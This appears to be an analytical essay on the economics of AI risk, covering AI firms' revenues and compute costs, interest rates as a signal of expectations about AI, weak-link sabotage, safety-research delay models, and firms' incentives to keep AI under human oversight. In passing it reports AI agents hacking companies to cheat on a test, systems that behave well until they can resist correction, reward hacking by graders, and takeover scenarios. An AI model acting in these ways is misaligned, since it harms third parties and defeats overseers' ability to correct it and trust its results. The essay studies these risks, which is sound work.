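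This pressure has so far had only a small effect on Anthropic, the leading company. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports from the company's filing for its stock-market listing that price cuts and discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026. That is under 4 percent of third-quarter revenue. OpenAI has also cut some prices to compete with cheaper models, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI’s annualised revenue crosses $40 billion as AI growth accelerates*.

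The price of compute has hurt Anthropic's profits. Its operating expenses rose from $10.6 billion to $17.5 billion in one quarter, and an operating profit of $974 million became a loss of $567 million. The company mainly blamed compute bought under short-term contracts, which it said "currently costs significantly more" than compute under its multi-year deals. Without a $2 billion expense for matching employees' charitable donations, Anthropic would still have made an operating profit. Its adjusted margin, which excludes that expense and stock-based pay, fell from 19 to 15 percent.

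Anthropic responded by committing to long-term supply. It has promised about $895 billion in future spending, mostly on compute and infrastructure, equal to 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. At the end of September, it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit. That would cover more than two years of expenses at the third-quarter rate even with no revenue, but only about a sixth of the commitments. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO*, Anthropic must make many of these payments whether or not it uses the capacity. If its revenue stopped growing, it could suddenly run short of money.

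Some of the outside money comes from suppliers. Amazon and Google sell computing power to Anthropic and are also among its largest shareholders. They have less spare cash than they did a year ago. Finance.ua's *Техногіганти втратили $900 млрд капіталізації через ШІ*, which summarizes Financial Times reporting, puts the combined free cash flow (cash left after capital spending) of Google, Meta and Amazon at minus $45.2 billion in the third quarter, down from $36.4 billion a year earlier. All three can still borrow and sell shares, so negative cash flow does not stop them from building, but it makes their plans depend more on what investors believe about AI.

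Investors were still willing to fund AI companies in November 2026, though nervously. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic shares slip 5% after record $107.3 billion IPO* reports that they ordered seven times as many Anthropic shares as were available, while other AI shares fell. If confidence collapsed, developers could lose funding for the largest training runs well before anyone reached a technical limit. Computing capacity would then grow more slowly, but the chips already installed would remain, and surviving developers could probably rent them cheaply.

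### Whether AI revenue has plateaued

Hanson considers such a crash a real possibility. On Overcoming Bias in November 2026, he wrote that AI firms' revenue from customers "has plateaued at levels far below what can justify current AI spending levels." The latest figures contradict his claim that revenue has plateaued, which is separate from his claim that it is too low to justify the spending.

| Developer | Second quarter of 2026 | Third quarter | Where the figures come from |
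|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $11.6 billion | $17 billion, up 47% | The company's filing; quarterly accounts are usually unaudited |
| OpenAI | about $6.7 billion, calculated from the growth rate | $10 billion, up nearly 50% | An unnamed person; OpenAI declined to comment |

The OpenAI figures come from The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*, which warns that the two companies have calculated revenue differently, so adding their figures together could mislead. Hanson probably wrote before the OpenAI figure was public, but Anthropic had already published its own. Anthropic's growth slowed sharply, from 144 percent in the previous quarter to 47 percent, but at that quarterly rate its revenue would still more than quadruple in a year.

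Reports about OpenAI's annualised revenue, which projects revenue from a short period over a full year, have been less reliable. Press reports in September put it at about $70 billion, but documents seen by the Financial Times put it close to $50 billion at the end of that month, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI revenue gap sparks fresh scrutiny of AI valuations*. An unnamed person told CNBC that the higher number included gross revenue from partnerships. The difference therefore comes from a change in definition, not a fall in revenue. The lower number is still above the $40 billion that unnamed sources reported in August.

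Hanson's other claim, about the level of revenue, is easier to defend. At their third-quarter rates, Anthropic and OpenAI together would bring in about $108 billion a year, while the four largest spenders plan to invest more than six times as much in 2026. This comparison makes the spending look more excessive than it is, because data centres last for years and also serve other customers. But the investment pays off only if AI revenue keeps growing very quickly, and one good quarter is not enough evidence that it will.

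### What interest rates reveal

Investors' behaviour might also show whether they expect AI to transform the economy at all. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued in an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum that anyone who expects explosive growth or extinction has less reason to save. An extra dollar later would be worth little to someone who is far richer by then and nothing to someone who is dead. If many people thought this way, borrowers would have to offer higher real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates to persuade them to lend.

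A standard formula in economics expresses both effects:

real interest rate ≈ impatience + yearly risk of extinction + θ × growth in consumption per person.

Here θ (theta) measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If θ is one, impatience is 1 percent and consumption grows by 2 percent a year, the real interest rate is about 3 percent. A 5 percent yearly risk of extinction would raise it to 8 percent. Without that risk, consumption growth of 30 percent a year would raise it to 31 percent.

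Such high rates follow only if investors are nearly certain of extinction or explosive growth. With ordinary growth, a bond that pays one inflation-adjusted dollar in 30 years is worth about 41 cents today. If investors see a 10 percent chance of extinction before it pays, they offer 37 cents. They would offer almost the same if they saw a 10 percent chance that growth stays at 2 percent for ten years and then jumps to 30 percent, because a dollar would be worth very little to them after such growth.

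| Chance of either extinction or explosive growth | 30-year real interest rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | about 3.35% |
| 50% | about 5.3% |
| 90% | about 10.6% |

Ordinary long-term interest rates are therefore good evidence that investors do not consider either outcome nearly certain. They are much weaker evidence against a 10 percent chance, because that would move rates by only a third of a percentage point, and many other things can do the same.

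Real interest rates over 30 to 50 years were low when Chow and colleagues wrote their essay, so they concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely for decades or markets were badly underestimating it. Halperin said real rates were still not particularly high in a podcast hosted by Zencastr and available by February 2026. Bond yields were rising by the autumn, according to the Reuters report *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026). But bond yields usually include expected inflation, and heavy borrowing to build data centres can raise them even if nobody expects an explosion.

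People who expect transformative AI may not save less, so their expectations may not raise interest rates. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) points out that economic growth can take different forms. For example, if AI produced a treatment that added decades of healthy life, people might want to save for it even though they expected to be richer. People who fear extinction may also keep saving, because their savings matter only if they survive.

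Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, finds that a further motive for saving strengthens the prediction. In his model, AI moves income from workers to the owners of AI systems, and each household's share depends on its wealth when the technology arrives, so households compete to accumulate wealth beforehand. In his baseline scenarios, one-year interest rates rise to 10 to 16 percent, compared with about 3 percent without this competition. If he is right, ordinary rates are even harder to reconcile with a widespread belief that such AI is imminent.

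But markets can be wrong. A trader who expects interest rates to rise can bet against long-term bonds, but profits only once other investors agree, and may have to pay to hold the position for years before then. A trader who expects extinction may never collect a profit. Traders therefore have less incentive to correct a mistake about AI than one about next year's harvest.

### Cowen's challenge

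In Marginal Revolution's *Mistakes in financial economics* (2026), the economist Tyler Cowen applies a similar test to individuals, challenging people who worry about AI risk to bet against the market. The writer Tom Chivers had objected that he expects AI to boost the economy enormously, so betting against shares would usually lose money. He added that in the unlikely event that AI kills everyone, the winnings would be worthless.

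Cowen answers that people worried about AI can keep their shares and spend $5,000 or $10,000 a year on put options that pay only if the market falls a long way. He says many disasters would cause great alarm first, so the options would pay off before anyone died. Since few of these people buy them, he suspects they don't really expect things to be that bad.

Matthew Yglesias replied in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I* (2026) that people who worry about AI safety have mostly given him optimistic investment advice, such as buying shares in the chipmaker Nvidia. They believe AI will become enormously powerful and that this carries some chance of extinction. The first belief matters more to an investor, and optimists share it, while the opposite view is that AI is a bubble. Yglesias admits it is a little embarrassing for the worriers that their position is so hard to tell apart from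 optimism.

Someone can take the risk of an AI catastrophe seriously and still find the options a poor purchase, though Cowen is right that a long warning period would give them time to pay. Suppose this person puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1 percent a year and expects a market crash to come first in half of the cases. To break even on that risk alone, the options would have to pay 200 times their cost. People often buy insurance that loses money on average because a payout is especially useful after a fire or an illness, but it would be much less useful shortly before extinction.

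A bet against the market can also pay off for unrelated reasons. AI shares fell in November 2026 amid worries about competition, valuations and regulation, so someone who had bet against them could have made money without learning anything about whether people will keep control of AI.

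## Whether slower economic change means less danger

Princeton's summary of the seminar by Jones and Tonetti suggests that slow growth may give people time to deal with AI's dangers. But Jones's own theory of weak links gives a reason to doubt that slow growth will also delay the dangers.

### Weak links as points of damage

Jones warns that AI's harms may come sooner than its benefits, because nothing else can make up for a weak link and damaging one therefore does serious harm.

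In the production function from the first section, disrupting a task can lower total output much more than improving it raises output. Suppose an economy has ten equally weighted tasks, each with an output of 1, and σ is 0.5. If AI raises one task's output tenfold, total output rises 10 percent, from 1 to 1 / (0.9 + 0.1 × 1/10) = 1 / 0.91. If someone instead cuts that task to a tenth of its normal output, total output falls 47 percent, to 1 / (0.9 + 0.1 × 10) = 1 / 1.9.

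| σ | One task becomes ten times better | One task falls to a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +10% | −47% |
| 1 | +26% | −21% |
| 2 | +48% | −13% |

When σ is 2, the gain is larger than the loss. So anyone who argues from a low σ that AI's benefits will come slowly must also accept that sabotage would do more harm.

Economic growth requires improvement in almost every task. With σ at 0.5, making nine of the ten tasks ten times better multiplies output by only 5.3. An attacker, however, needs just one capability and can choose where to use it. If twenty targets each have an independent 95 percent chance of withstanding an attack, the chance that all of them do is 36 percent.

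AI's abilities are uneven, and some ability to do damage has arrived well before any economic transformation. Jones reports in slides from February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.5 did better than any human on a two-hour coding exam set by Anthropic. Later that year, a swarm of AI agents hacked several companies in an attempt to cheat on a test. Noahpinion's *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* cites the incident as one reason for growing public alarm. Yet most people still live much as they did before, as Noahpinion observes in another post, and productivity growth has been decent but not amazing. This one incident doesn't show how much damage such systems could do to a well-defended bank.

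Spare capacity makes an economy much less fragile than the example suggests. If a backup restores the damaged task to half its normal output, total output falls by 9 percent instead of 47. Quick repair also helps, because a 47 percent fall that lasts a week reduces the year's output by less than 1 percent. Neither helps much against a disaster that nobody can undo, such as an engineered pandemic or a permanent loss of control.

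Attackers have weak links too. Someone with a perfect design for a weapon may lack the materials or skill to build it. Defenders can also use the same AI to find faults in their systems before anyone exploits them, but a bank, for example, then has to test each repair and install it on thousands of old machines. The same kind of slow adoption holds back economic growth.

The example also measures only lost output, which suits Jones's worry about the financial system, since most of the economy depends on it. It suits his worry about a hacked virology lab less well, because the lab contributes almost nothing to GDP and its danger comes from what it stores.

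### Risk per year and risk per step

Even a delay in AI progress itself does not always reduce the danger. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, distinguish the risk of living with a dangerous technology, which accumulates as long as the technology exists, from the risk of developing a new one. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, compares the two to the dangers of mountaineering, where a climber can die on any day spent high up and on any new stretch of the climb. A slower climber still has to climb the same stretches and spends more days on the mountain doing so.

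Suppose AI has to pass through ten steps of capability, each with a 2 percent chance of catastrophe. The chance of getting through all ten safely is 0.98 to the tenth power, or about 82 percent, so the total risk is about 18 percent whether the steps take ten years or a hundred.

Now suppose safety research halves the risk per step every five years. With slower progress, researchers then know more by the time each step happens. In the table, the first step happens immediately and carries the full 2 percent risk. The last two rows add a constant yearly risk from other sources.

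| | One step a year, over 10 years | One step every two years, over 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Risk stays at 2% per step | 18% | 18% |
| Risk per step halves every five years | 11% | 7.5% |
| The same, plus 0.25% a year from other sources | 13.2% | 12.0% |
| The same, plus 0.5% a year from other sources | 15.4% | 16.3% |

Delay makes no difference in the first row, helps in the next two, and makes things slightly worse in the last, where the extra ten years add more risk than the safety research removes. With these numbers, slowing down stops being worthwhile once the other risks exceed about 0.4 percent a year. Those risks could include AI systems already in use, or a war or pandemic that better technology would have helped to prevent.

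The columns describe the speed of AI progress, which can be very different from the speed of economic growth. The economy could change slowly because hospitals and factories take decades to adopt AI, even while developers release a better model every few months. The limits on research compute, chips and funding therefore matter more for safety than the weak links in the wider economy.

Delay also helps only if safety research can progress while AI does not. If researchers can learn how to make a model safe only by studying that model or one very like it, the risk falls as they study each new model, and waiting longer between models does not reduce it further. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, assumes that waiting helps when he proposes slowing AI development so that, in words Noahpinion quotes, "risk prevention has time to keep up".

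Gan calculates how productive safety research would have to be for a short delay to work. He models one developer over the period between an AI that automates software engineering and one that outperforms top experts at nearly all mental work. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects this period to last 18 months at full speed, and its worked example gives a 75 percent chance of catastrophe during that period. In Gan's scenario, a regulator wants to hold the risk to about 1 percent a month and can allow 12 months of delay, because a longer delay might let a rival catch up.

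Without protection, the final model would be about 57 times too dangerous, so safety research has to halve the risk almost six times. If the developer devoted all its compute to safety, each halving would take 2.9 months, or about 17 months altogether. The developer has 30 months, so to finish in time, safety research needs to be at least 57 percent as productive as Gan assumes.

A pause also frees compute for safety research, because the developer's stock of chips keeps growing. Compute quadruples every year in Gan's scenario, so a developer that waits a year can repeat its original development with an eighth of its compute instead of half. It reaches every milestone a year late, but it can use much of the compute it saves for safety research. If that research is only just productive enough to keep both of the regulator's promises, this plan cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 percent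 to 8 percent. Customers lose 13 percent of the value of the services they would have received over five years.

Those results depend on the AI Futures Project's judgments, because nobody has measured how much danger a month of safety research removes. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) fits a similar model to a judgment about risk and estimates that a normal level of safety research halves the danger about every eight months. At that rate, a year of research cuts later risk to about 36 percent of what it would have been, the figure that *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) uses. If a halving takes five years, as in the table, a year of research cuts it only to 87 percent. A year's delay could therefore be very valuable or barely worthwhile, and no experiment has yet shown which.

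### What the models of growth and risk assume

Trammell and Aschenbrenner explain that in Jones's *The A.I. Dilemma*, all the risk comes from progress itself, as if each advance were another turn at Russian roulette. Total risk in such a model depends on how far society advances before it stops, not on how fast it advances, as in the first row of the table.

In later work Jones asks how much society should spend on reducing the danger. He values preventing one death at $10 million, so avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head. If the danger is spread over two decades, this value would justify spending about 5 percent of GDP a year, even if nobody cared about future generations. He notes that the calculation leaves out how effective the spending would be, but he thinks $100 billion a year, a third of 1 percent of American GDP, is easy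 to justify.

Spending more on safety research can partly substitute for delay. If more money doubled the speed of that research, so that the risk per step halved every two and a half years, one step a year would carry the same 7.5 percent risk as one step every two years does in the table, without another ten years of exposure to other dangers. But money may not speed up research that much, especially if few people know how to do it.

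Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that faster technological progress usually makes long-term survival more likely. They first assume that the yearly risk of catastrophe depends only on the level of technology. Society has to pass through every level, so faster progress means less time at the dangerous ones. It also brings safety sooner if technology eventually makes the world safe, but if technology never does, a catastrophe is certain eventually at any speed. Stopping progress would not prevent one either, because even a small yearly risk eventually leads to disaster if it never falls.

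They then add people who can give up some consumption to be safer. As people get richer, an extra purchase matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so they give up more for safety. The yearly risk first rises with technology and then falls, which they call an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after the economist Simon Kuznets, who proposed that inequality follows a similar path. Health spending offers some support for this. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) points out that its share of total spending has risen dramatically.

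In their own worked example, a sudden ten-year leap in technology raises the chance of long-term survival only from about 65 percent to 65.7 percent. A modest risk caused by the leap itself would cancel that gain.

Their results also change when development is the source of the danger. The outcome then depends on ζ (zeta), their measure of how strongly the yearly risk responds to the pace of progress. If ζ is one, doubling the pace doubles the yearly risk, but total risk stays the same because the danger lasts half as long. Total risk doubles if ζ is two, because doubling the pace then quadruples the yearly risk. Yearly risk could rise this steeply if developers in a hurry skip tests.

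A good policy response makes speed less dangerous. Once society has begun to sacrifice consumption for safety, a brief acceleration lowers total risk as long as

ζ < 1 + β / (γ − 1).

Here β measures how much safety each sacrifice of consumption provides, and γ, which must be above 1, measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If both are 2, the limit is 3, so a burst of progress would lower total risk even if ζ were 2. The formula assumes that one safety measure can protect against several experiments. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give the example of testing wastewater for new diseases, which works however many laboratories are running. The assumption doesn't hold for safety equipment that each laboratory has to buy for itself.

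The argument for speed holds only if all technologies advance together. In one example, safety measures improve on a fixed schedule while dangerous technology speeds up, and the chance of survival drops to zero. AI could easily follow this pattern, because writing a law or rebuilding a hospital takes years, however capable the latest model is.

Weak links add a further problem because they can delay the wealth that, in this model, makes people willing to pay for safety. If AI becomes dangerous before it makes people much richer, they face the danger while they are still reluctant to make large sacrifices. Slow economic growth would then be bad for safety, contrary to the hope expressed in the Princeton summary.

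The model also assumes that governments respond sensibly. A commenter in the forum discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* objects that countries, however rich, may build dangerous technology out of fear of their rivals. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that a sufficiently severe and lasting policy failure could reverse their conclusion. In the abstract of a later version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) still conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically above zero and may be high. This counts against stopping all technological progress, but it is much weaker evidence against slowing AI while everything else continues.

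Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, come closest to a formal argument that slow growth means safety. In their model AI causes an existential catastrophe only after it takes over the most important decisions, and growth explodes only after such a takeover, because human managers and politicians would otherwise slow everything down. The chance of catastrophe is

p₁ × p₂ × (p₃ + (1 − p₃) × p₄).

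The four probabilities are that AI able to do every job arrives, that it takes over, that its goals are wrong from the start, and that people cannot correct goals that go wrong later. If each is 50 percent, the result is about 19 percent.

This supports the economists less than it seems to. Explosive growth requires a takeover, but a misaligned system could take control and cause a disaster before growth had time to rise. The model also leaves out accidents and deliberate misuse, which can cause harm without a takeover. And the human decisions that keep growth slow may not last. In online comments, Growiec describes a firm that automates everything except its chief executive, who holds the firm back until a competitor with an automated chief executive drives it out of business.

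Growiec and Prettner also ask how much immediate extinction risk a government acting for everyone should accept in return for growth of 30 percent a year. The answer depends on θ, which, as in the discussion of interest rates, measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. With future well-being discounted at 3 percent a year, the acceptable risk is 45 percent if θ is 1, but only 0.28 percent if θ is 1.5. (The 0.28 percent comes from their table; their text gives 0.0028 percent, apparently by mistake.) When θ is above 1, there is a limit to how much good wealth can do, and people already close to that limit have little to gain from taking the risk.

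How close people are to the ceiling depends on how far their consumption is assumed to exceed the minimum they need to survive. The results in the table imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that minimum, which is the ratio one would get by measuring consumption in dollars a year and setting the minimum at one dollar. With θ at 1.5, such people already have 99.5 percent of all the well-being that wealth could give them. If they consumed 100 times the minimum, they would have 90 percent of it, and the same formula would put the acceptable risk at about 6 percent. That is still far below many of the published estimates of AI risk that Growiec and Prettner list, so the result supports their case for more safety research but not their claim that almost no risk is acceptable.

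### Smith's case against arguing over an explosion

Noah Smith, who writes Noahpinion, argued in November 2026 that people who worry about AI safety spend too much time on whether an intelligence explosion is coming. He thinks one will happen if it is possible. Halving the pace of progress might delay it from 2028 to 2030, or from 2032 to 2037, but he calls a few extra years "small potatoes". He thinks only a complete halt could prevent it, and he doesn't believe anyone could achieve one. He also expects AI to improve so suddenly in an explosion that research on controlling it would immediately fall behind.

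Gaining a few years could matter a lot, depending on how quickly safety research reduces the danger. If research halves the danger every eight months, two years cut it to an eighth, but if a halving takes five years, two years cut it only to about three quarters. Smith's conclusion therefore depends on his claim that safety research would fall behind, making what people had learned from weaker systems useless when they needed it. He may be right, but that depends on how well safety knowledge carries over to stronger models, and Gan finds that his own results also depend heavily on this.

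Others conclude from the same short timelines that every extra year matters. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi writes that he has seen no plan that would make superintelligence likely to go well if developers built it in 2027. According to the same post, the AI researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months and wants a pause until alignment and security are much better.

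Smith is more convincing when he argues that AI doesn't need to explode to be dangerous. In about three years, AI went from failing at simple addition to solving problems that had defeated human mathematicians, without what people would call an explosion. At this rate, he expects it to surpass people in most fields within a fairly small number of years. In his introduction to Fist and Khan's *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, he sees a substantial chance that AI will kill most people within a decade or two by designing viruses. He considers it secondary whether a lone individual, a cult or an AI system releases them. Steady progress can supply the one capability such an attacker needs.

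He also doubts that smooth progress in AI will produce smooth changes in the economy. Firms tend to ignore a technology until it is good enough to be worth buying, and then adopt it quickly. Noahpinion cites studies of electrification and computer-controlled machines that found such bursts of adoption. Dangerous abilities may develop the same way. A system that can carry out nine tenths of an attack may do no harm, and a slightly better one may complete it. A long period without disasters is therefore weak evidence that the next model is safe.

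Some precautions are therefore worth taking whichever forecast is right, such as better security at biological laboratories. Other decisions depend on the forecast. If each step of AI progress takes a year, a government can study one model before the next arrives and tighten its rules if something goes wrong. If an explosion packs ten steps into a few months, rules based on that evidence will come too late, so the government will have to decide beforehand when to stop.

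## Whether firms profit from keeping AI under control

Governments would have less to decide in advance if developers had good commercial reasons to keep AI under control. Hanson expects customers and the law to give developers those reasons. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect market forces to provide much of the incentive, and regulation to provide it where markets don't.

### Why control can pay

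The AI system with the lowest running cost often doesn't have the lowest total cost, because mistakes also cost money. Suppose a system prepares customs declarations for $1 each and gets 2 percent of them wrong. If a person checks each one, the cost rises to $4 and the error rate falls to 0.1 percent. When a wrong declaration costs the importer $500 in fines and delays, the unchecked system costs an average of $11 per declaration and the checked one $4.50. When a mistake costs only $20, the totals are $1.40 and $4.02, so checking isn't worth the money.

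Economic Forces' *You are not a horse* (2026) similarly argues that where an error does far more damage than automation saves, as in surgery and aviation, "human-supervised production wins regardless of how cheap AI becomes." This holds in the example, where an unchecked system's errors would cause $10 of damage per declaration even if the system cost nothing to run. But an importer would stop paying for checks if the system became reliable enough. At an error rate of 0.5 percent, the total cost without checks would be only $3.50 per declaration.

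Narayanan and Kapoor predict that poorly controlled AI will be "too error prone to make business sense." They also expect organisations to let a system make important decisions only after it has worked reliably in lower-stakes settings. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws on the way, its owner would shut it down and redesign it long before putting it in charge of anything important.

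Some experience so far supports this view. Alignment methods have been pivotal to AI's commercial success, according to *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, a September 2026 essay in Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter. In *Steering AI Beyond Automation*, Unger and Narayanan report that a small but growing number of businesses, disappointed by full automation, have become interested in AI that works alongside people.

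The law can add to these incentives by making developers pay for accidents. If a developer faces a 2 percent chance each year of having to pay $100 million, its expected loss is $2 million a year, so a safeguard that halves the chance is worth up to $1 million a year. An insurer that understood the risk would charge a developer with the safeguard less, so the developer would save money every year, not only in years when the safeguard prevented an accident. *A Well Traveled Path Forward for AI Products* describes the same effect among carmakers.

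Narayanan and Kapoor's best example is self-driving cars. Waymo deployed its cars cautiously and now leads the industry in safety. Cruise was more aggressive. A regulator revoked its licence, it fell behind, and its owner decided to close it. Uber had a notoriously lax safety culture and had to sell its self-driving unit. Narayanan and Kapoor think differences in safety helped cause these results. They are probably right about Cruise, but the regulator punished it as well as customers. Crashes also happen in public, and investigators can usually establish which car was responsible.

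The same essay lists industries with worse safety records, including steamboats, mining and meatpacking. Companies in these industries competed by cutting safety, because other people suffered the harm and buyers could not judge the danger. Regulation ended this practice by making companies bear the cost of the harm. Companies therefore have a financial incentive to control AI when the people it harms can recognise the harm and make the company pay.

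### Harm larger than the firm

Suppose a developer is worth $1 trillion, and each year there is a 0.1 percent chance that its systems will do $50 trillion of harm to other people. A safeguard that costs $10 billion a year would halve that chance. It would save others $25 billion a year on average (0.05 percent of $50 trillion), so society should want the developer to buy it. But the developer cannot lose more than the $1 trillion it is worth, so the safeguard saves it at most $0.5 billion a year. A developer that cared only about profit would refuse to buy it, even if the courts were certain to take everything the developer had after a disaster.

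| Size of the possible harm | Yearly value to others of halving the risk | Yearly value to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $0.05 billion | $0.05 billion |
| $1 trillion | $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion |
| $50 trillion | $25 billion | $0.5 billion |

Liability gives the developer the right incentive in the first two rows. Beyond $1 trillion, additional harm costs it nothing.

The people who run the company would suffer in a catastrophe too. But if all its 5,000 employees died, and the company valued each life at the $10 million that Jones uses, halving the risk would be worth only another $25 million a year to it. Executives may also want to protect the rest of humanity, but that would be a moral motive rather than a financial one.

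A better defense of the market is that one safeguard can prevent both small failures and large ones. If the $10 billion safeguard also prevented ordinary errors that cost the developer $12 billion a year in lost sales, the developer would buy it for that reason alone. Monitoring that stops an agent from deleting a customer's files might also stop it from doing something much worse. This argument doesn't work for a system that behaves well until it can resist correction, because such a system would make few of the ordinary errors that customers notice. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as an engineering problem and think developers can detect it with AI's help, but customers would not be paying developers to look for it.

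Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a very large company might "take down civilization with it" before its poor safety record drove it out of business. They would rather prevent such concentrations of power than rely on the company's caution. Smaller companies may be able to do less damage, but they also have less to lose. If a developer worth $10 billion could cause the same $50 trillion of harm, it would gain at most $5 million a year from halving the risk.

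### Quality that buyers cannot see

Customers can reward a safer product only if they can tell that it is safer. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, point out that the first widely used AI products did work that people could check in seconds, such as chat, images and short pieces of code. So the market's record so far comes mostly from the cases buyers could judge best. For more specialised work, *Redrawing the AI Map* (2026) notes that customers may not be able to tell whether a result is correct, even after using it, unless an expert evaluates it.

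When buyers can measure only part of what they want, stronger rewards can make the product worse. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed this in 1991 for employees with several tasks. Suppose a teacher splits ten hours a week between drilling pupils for a test and teaching them to reason, which the test does not measure. Pupils need both, so suppose the value of the teaching is the hours of drilling multiplied by the hours of reasoning. An even split gives 5 × 5 = 25. If the school pays a bonus for test scores and the teacher moves to eight hours of drilling, scores rise but the value falls to 8 × 2 = 16. Holmström and Milgrom concluded that an employer who cannot measure an important task may do best to pay a fixed salary.

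Buyers can compare AI systems' scores on public tests, so developers have reason to put staff and chips into raising those scores. They have less reason to prevent failures that no buyer will discover before signing a contract.

The same problem arises in training. If graders in reinforcement learning reward answers that look right, the system gets better at producing answers that look right. Those answers often are right, but when the grader can't tell, wrong ones earn the same reward. The teacher's professional pride somewhat limits the effect of the bonus, and the school can cancel it. Reinforcement learning doesn't work without rewards, so developers have to measure more of what they want.

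According to the Berkman Klein Center (2026), a paper that Kapoor and Narayanan co-wrote with others proposes that developers measure an AI agent's reliability separately from its accuracy. Two agents might each complete 90 percent of their tasks, but one always fails at the same kind of task while the other fails unpredictably. A buyer can give the first agent's weak tasks to a person, but has to check everything the second one does. Better measures of reliability would help buyers penalize ordinary unreliability, but would help much less with failures so rare that they never occur in a test.

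Even after harm occurs, people may be unable to trace it to a product. Narayanan and Kapoor use this to explain why market forces improved transport more than social media. If a car is at fault in a crash, the manufacturer's reputation usually suffers at once, whereas researchers still disagree about how much harm recommendation algorithms do. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble cars and others to resemble social media.

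### Use inside the developer

A developer can use a new model for its own research before selling it. At that point nobody outside the company has tried the model on less important work, so it is entirely up to the developer whether the model moves gradually to more important work, as Narayanan and Kapoor describe. If the model then harms someone outside the company who has no contract with the developer, customers may not notice.

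Developers have their own reasons to control these systems, since a misaligned agent could ruin experiments or leak valuable software. But delays also cost them money. Suppose a developer's agents do research worth $10 million a day, and requiring a person to approve risky actions would slow them by a fifth. The approvals would cost the developer $730 million a year. If it expects to lose $100 million a year to accidents without them, it will skip the approvals, even if they would prevent another $1 billion a year in expected harm to outsiders.

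Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who proposed the "normal technology" framework, have changed their minds about this more than about any other part of their case for safety. Their newsletter's September essay admits that they paid too little attention to risks during development and testing and were "too confident that companies would take basic control precautions." Narayanan had also made an exception for recursive self-improvement in a keynote that July, *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026). That process would begin inside a developer, where customers have the least influence.

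### When checking becomes the largest cost

Control also depends on people reviewing what AI systems produce or do, and their time is limited. Narayanan and Kapoor see an advantage in this bottleneck. They expect people to specify tasks and oversee results wherever one AI system's work passes to another, which keeps the whole process understandable. They concede that firms will always be tempted to remove such bottlenecks and let AI do larger tasks from end to end, but expect the added danger to act as "a natural check". In an interview with Lichtenberg (2026), *Princeton's 'AI Snake Oil' author says the real fear isn't thinking machines*, Narayanan said that AI can increase the checking and supervision in a job. He compared the future of office work to construction, where cranes lift the steel but a person still decides where each beam goes.

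Catalini and colleagues expect firms to give in to the temptation to save money by checking AI's work less. In their model, the cost of automating a task falls as chips improve and knowledge accumulates, while the cost of checking the result falls much more slowly because it depends on people's time and experience. Checking then becomes the largest cost and the easiest one to cut. The figures below are invented.

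| | Before AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of writing a report | $100 | $1 |
| Cost of checking it | $10 | $10 |
| Total | $110 | $11 |
| Saving from halving the checks | 4.5% | 45% |

A manager who would never have risked the company's reputation to save 4.5 percent may be willing to risk it to save 45 percent. Catalini and colleagues call work that is cheap to automate but too expensive to verify the "Runaway Risk Zone." Firms that use unchecked systems for this work keep the gains and pass much of the risk to everyone else.

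Code review on software teams is already under some strain. *The Humans Become the Bottleneck* (nomuraya, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Faros AI, which sells software for monitoring programming teams. Teams that used AI heavily merged 98 percent more code changes, while review times rose 91 percent and bug rates 9 percent. These are second-hand figures from a vendor, and teams that adopt AI heavily may differ from others in other ways. The figures suggest that most firms let work queue up for reviewers instead of abandoning review. This kept people in control, as Narayanan would hope, but the delay also made review an obvious step to cut for anyone who wanted to work faster.

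A firm can also keep its reviewers but stop relying on them. Narayanan warned Lichtenberg about the "moral crumple zone", in which a person takes the blame for an automated system that they have too little information or authority to control. A reviewer who has 30 seconds for each decision can sign off on it but provides very little protection. The number of people "in the loop" is therefore poor evidence of how much control they have.

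Catalini and colleagues add that automation may reduce the supply of good reviewers. People learn to recognise mistakes by doing routine work when they are young, and AI is taking over that work. Experienced staff also turn what they know into training data for the systems that will replace them. Both effects would take years to become serious, so they matter more if AI advances slowly than if there is an intelligence explosion.

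AI could do much of the checking, but two similar systems may make the same mistakes. Two independent checkers that each miss a tenth of errors will together miss one in a hundred, but if the second is a copy of the first and overlooks the same things, they will still miss one in ten. Narayanan and Kapoor are more hopeful, partly because developers can inspect a model's internals as well as its answers. *Redrawing the AI Map* similarly predicts that the cost of verification will matter less if it is high only because nobody has invested in better tools. Catalini and colleagues also think firms could make money from verification by selling results that customers can trust. Their paper is a theoretical model and does not measure how quickly checking is getting cheaper.

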